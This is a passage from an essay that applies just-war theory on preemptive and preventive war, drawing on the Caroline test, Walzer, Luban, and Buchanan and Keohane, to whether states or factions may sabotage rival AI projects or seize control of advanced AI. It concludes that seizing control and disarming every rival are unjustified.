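The test separates preemptive action, against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive action, against a threat that may arise later. The United Nations Charter looks stricter still, since it allows states to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute whether it preserves the older right to preempt. The Charter lets the Security Council authorise force against a mere threat, but China, Russia and the United States would each veto any action against themselves.

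The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a looser standard in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought a state may strike first when an enemy has clearly shown that it intends to do harm, is actively preparing to do it, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited. He believed Israel met this standard when it attacked Egypt in June 1967, even though Egypt may not have been about to attack. He still rejected wars fought merely to stop a rival from growing stronger.

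An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, argues that preemptive and preventive war do not differ morally in principle. It considers preemptive war more legitimate because there is usually better evidence that the enemy will attack. Such evidence is hard to get. The essay cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who counted only three preemptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six Day War of 1967.

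### Luban's argument about general rules

In *Preventive War* (2004), the legal philosopher David Luban begins with the usual case for such wars, which is that they protect the security of the state, which is worth protecting, and that fighting now is better than fighting later. He grants that both claims may sometimes be true, but he argues against a general permission to fight preventive wars.

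1. The test of a moral rule about war is what would happen if most states followed it most of the time.
2. If one state may attack because fighting now looks better than fighting later, every other state may do the same.
3. The rule would therefore permit many more wars. India and Pakistan could each attack the other, and during the Cold War either superpower could have struck first if it saw a favourable moment.
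4. Many of these wars would rest on poor judgement. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, people facing great danger seldom think clearly, and even the rival's leaders may not know what they will do in a few years.
5. The rule would itself create threats, because each rival would know that the other felt entitled to attack it.
6. States would therefore do better to reject the rule, even though it would permit some wars worth fighting.

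Governments could also lie about threats. Luban puts less weight on this, because the rest of his argument applies even to honest governments. He adds that a doctrine of preventive war turns ordinary decisions, such as buying weapons or making alliances, into reasons for war. In a contest to control AI, building a data centre could become such a reason.

Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that under a general permission each of twenty pairs of hostile states has a 1% chance of war every year. The chance of at least one war within ten years is then 87%, even though each government might think it was running only a small risk. If a stricter rule cut each pair's yearly chance to 0.1%, the ten-year chance would be 18%.

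In *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), the economist John Quiggin made a similar point about the American judge Richard Posner, who had defended preemptive war with a numerical example. Quiggin agreed that consequences matter but asked whether they should be used to judge the single act or the general rule. The action threshold q* is used to judge a single act, so it needs the same scrutiny.

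Glover's essay contains an objection to Luban's first step. Glover rejects the question "what if everyone did it?" because the philosopher David Lyons had argued that, once an act is fully described, the question has the same answer as "what would this one act do?" The world might be fine if everyone followed the rule "strike only when the rival really would have attacked and waiting would be worse". Glover also warns that a country which disarmed because universal disarmament would be best might be destroyed.

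But no government can follow that rule. It can only strike when it *believes* the rival would have attacked, and its belief may be wrong. Rivals will also respond to the rule they think it is following. This is a prediction about consequences, so Glover, who asks consequentialists to take account of spirals, could accept it.

A defender of seizing control might also object that Luban worries about frequent wars, whereas a successful seizure could happen only once, since nobody could later copy the winner. But the rule would cause harm before anyone had won, while every faction could still use it against the others.

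### Can the rule be limited?

Supporters of preventive war often argue that Britain and France might have prevented the Second World War by attacking Germany early enough in the 1930s. Luban accepts that such an attack could have been justified. He therefore defends a limited rule that permits preventive war only against rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. Only the likely victim may attack. On this view, Iraqi weapons might have given Iran or Israel, but not the United States, a reason to attack Iraq in 2003.

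Luban also changes the meaning of imminence, suggesting that an attack from a rogue state can count as imminent if it is very likely, say 80%, even if it is not close in time. But he refuses to let small yearly risks add up to this level. A 10% chance of attack each year becomes 80% in just over fifteen years, yet the yearly risk may reflect only the possibility that the rival could change its plans or blunder into war. He wants evidence about the rival's record, policies and probable intentions. Proof that Saddam Hussein was seeking nuclear weapons to give to terrorists would have counted, but guesses about what his successors might do would not. Much of the fear about Chinese AI concerns what the Chinese Communist Party might do with a capability it does not yet have.

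The limited rule covers threats of armed attack on a people's basic rights, but not threats to its prosperity. Otherwise, Luban says, it would have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, since Japan depended on imported raw materials that the American navy could cut off. Under the same limit, export controls that hurt China's economy would not give it a right to attack foreign chip factories. AI could let one country dominate another without an armed attack, and it would be reasonable to extend the rule to cover that. The faction would then need evidence that its rival planned to dominate others and not just to get rich from AI, as almost every country hopes to do.

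Some supporters of an American victory might prefer a rule that only democracies may use. Other governments would have no reason to respect such a rule and could write one that favoured themselves. Luban's criteria are better because outsiders can check them, but they do not clearly single out China. China threatens Taiwan and represses its own people, but it has not fought a major war since invading Vietnam in 1979. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and tried to replace dozens of governments during the Cold War. As a likely victim, Taiwan would have a better claim than the United States to act first against China, but even Taiwan would be entitled only to defend itself.

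Others think Luban concedes too much. Henry Shue (2005), a philosopher at Oxford, read Luban's article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy and asked whether that policy made the world more dangerous for the United States. According to a later review by Byrne, Shue accepts early attack only under conditions that Byrne considers impossible to meet.

### Making the attacker answer to others

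In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane would permit some preventive attacks if the attacker had to answer to other countries. A government that wanted to use force would have to present its case in advance and accept an impartial review afterwards, with penalties if it had acted without good reason. Governments that opposed the attack would also have to answer for their decision, since blocking action against a real threat can lead to deaths.

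Requiring a majority to agree before anyone seized control would make the decision depend less on the most frightened actor. In the earlier example of five factions watching an outsider, there was a 29% chance that at least one would seize control needlessly. With a majority requirement, that chance would fall to about 0.3% if the factions' errors were independent. The prospect of penalties would also give each government a reason to check its evidence.

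The proposal suits limited attacks much better than a seizure of control. If a country bombs a laboratory, other countries can still inspect the ruins, demand compensation or impose sanctions. A faction that had seized control of advanced AI could ignore the reviewers, whatever it had promised them.

In a later article, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane looked for ways round a Security Council veto. Countries could agree in advance to accept intervention in certain circumstances. Those with advanced AI might agree that if inspectors caught one of them preparing to seize control, the others could disable its data centres. This would partly answer McMahan's worry about liability, because the target would have broken a rule it had accepted. But China and the United States would both have to sign, and neither has shown any willingness to do so.

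### From keeping a lead to disarming rivals

The table applies these tests to three of the acts that people have defended with the preemption argument.

| Act | Caroline test | Walzer's standard | Luban's limited rule | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building quickly or restricting chip exports | Not needed, as no force is used | Not needed | Not needed | Possible |
| Sabotaging one dangerous project | Met only if an attack is about to begin | Met only with clear evidence of hostile intent and active preparation | Met only by a likely victim of a rogue state | Possible if the saboteur can be identified |
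| Disarming every rival | Not met | Not met | Not met | Impossible once nobody can contest the winner |

The policies in the top row still need to be justified, because they can frighten rivals and harm people who depend on trade. But a government does not need a right to strike first to seek a lead, and every country can try to lead without causing the wars that Luban fears.

Sabotage is harder to judge. Disabling a system hours before its owner used it to cripple other countries' defences could pass even the Caroline test, if the damage were limited and no milder measure would work. Damaging an ordinary training run because it might lead to such a system would be preventive. Walzer's standard could allow some action between these two cases, but nobody has publicly shown that China's leaders intend to seize control.

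Disarming every rival is unjustified for a simpler reason: most of the targets have done nothing to warrant it. Even if China met every condition for a rogue state, a faction that wanted uncontested control would also have to overpower India, France and everyone else able to resist it, and self-defence against China would not give the faction a right to rule the others.

The Caroline test concerns states, but its conditions are also useful inside a country. If engineers discovered that their chief executive was using an AI system to carry out a coup that night, they could reasonably shut it down. Taking command of the system themselves would be more than they needed to do to stop the coup. If the coup were months away, they would still have a choice of means, including courts, regulators and the press.

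### When waiting may be too late

The rule of imminence assumes that a country can see an attack coming or survive the first strike. If a rival's AI could improve itself in secret and disable everyone's defences within hours, a country could do neither. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, notes that waiting for an actual attack once seemed reasonable partly because a country could often still defend itself successfully. President George W. Bush made a similar argument in 2002, saying that "if we wait for threats to materialize, we will have waited too long" (quoted in The American Conservative's *The U.S. Should Reject Preventive War*). The United States invaded Iraq the next year and found no stockpiles of the weapons it had feared.

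Bush's mistake does not prove that waiting is always safe. Some lawyers accept that a country may act at its last opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack is not close in time. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an expert study of international law and cyber operations, takes this view, but only if the attacker is clearly committed to attacking. Without that condition, a faction that thought its rival might become unbeatable at any moment could treat every month as its last chance.

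Secrecy also makes a strike less likely to work, because the attacker has to find the project first. Levy, a political scientist, lists Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor among attacks meant to keep a rival from crossing a military threshold. The bombing destroyed the reactor, but some historians believe it drove Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. A country that bombed one large data centre might similarly lead its rival to build several hidden ones.

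The philosopher Randall Dipert thinks that some preventive wars are morally justified and that most resistance to them comes from doubts about what anyone can know. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is preparing a seizure. A warning sign, such as the sudden transfer of chips to a guarded site, appears 90% of the time when the rival is preparing one and 10% of the time when it isn't. One warning raises the chance to only 32%. A second, independent and equally reliable, raises it to 81%, just above the level Luban suggests.

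Waiting for the second warning therefore makes sense if the decisive step would take weeks. If it would take an afternoon, a faction could respond only with something prepared in advance, and what it prepared would matter more than its rule about when to strike. A plan to shut down one dangerous project, usable only if several countries agreed, would leave them all able to correct a false alarm, unlike a plan to seize control.
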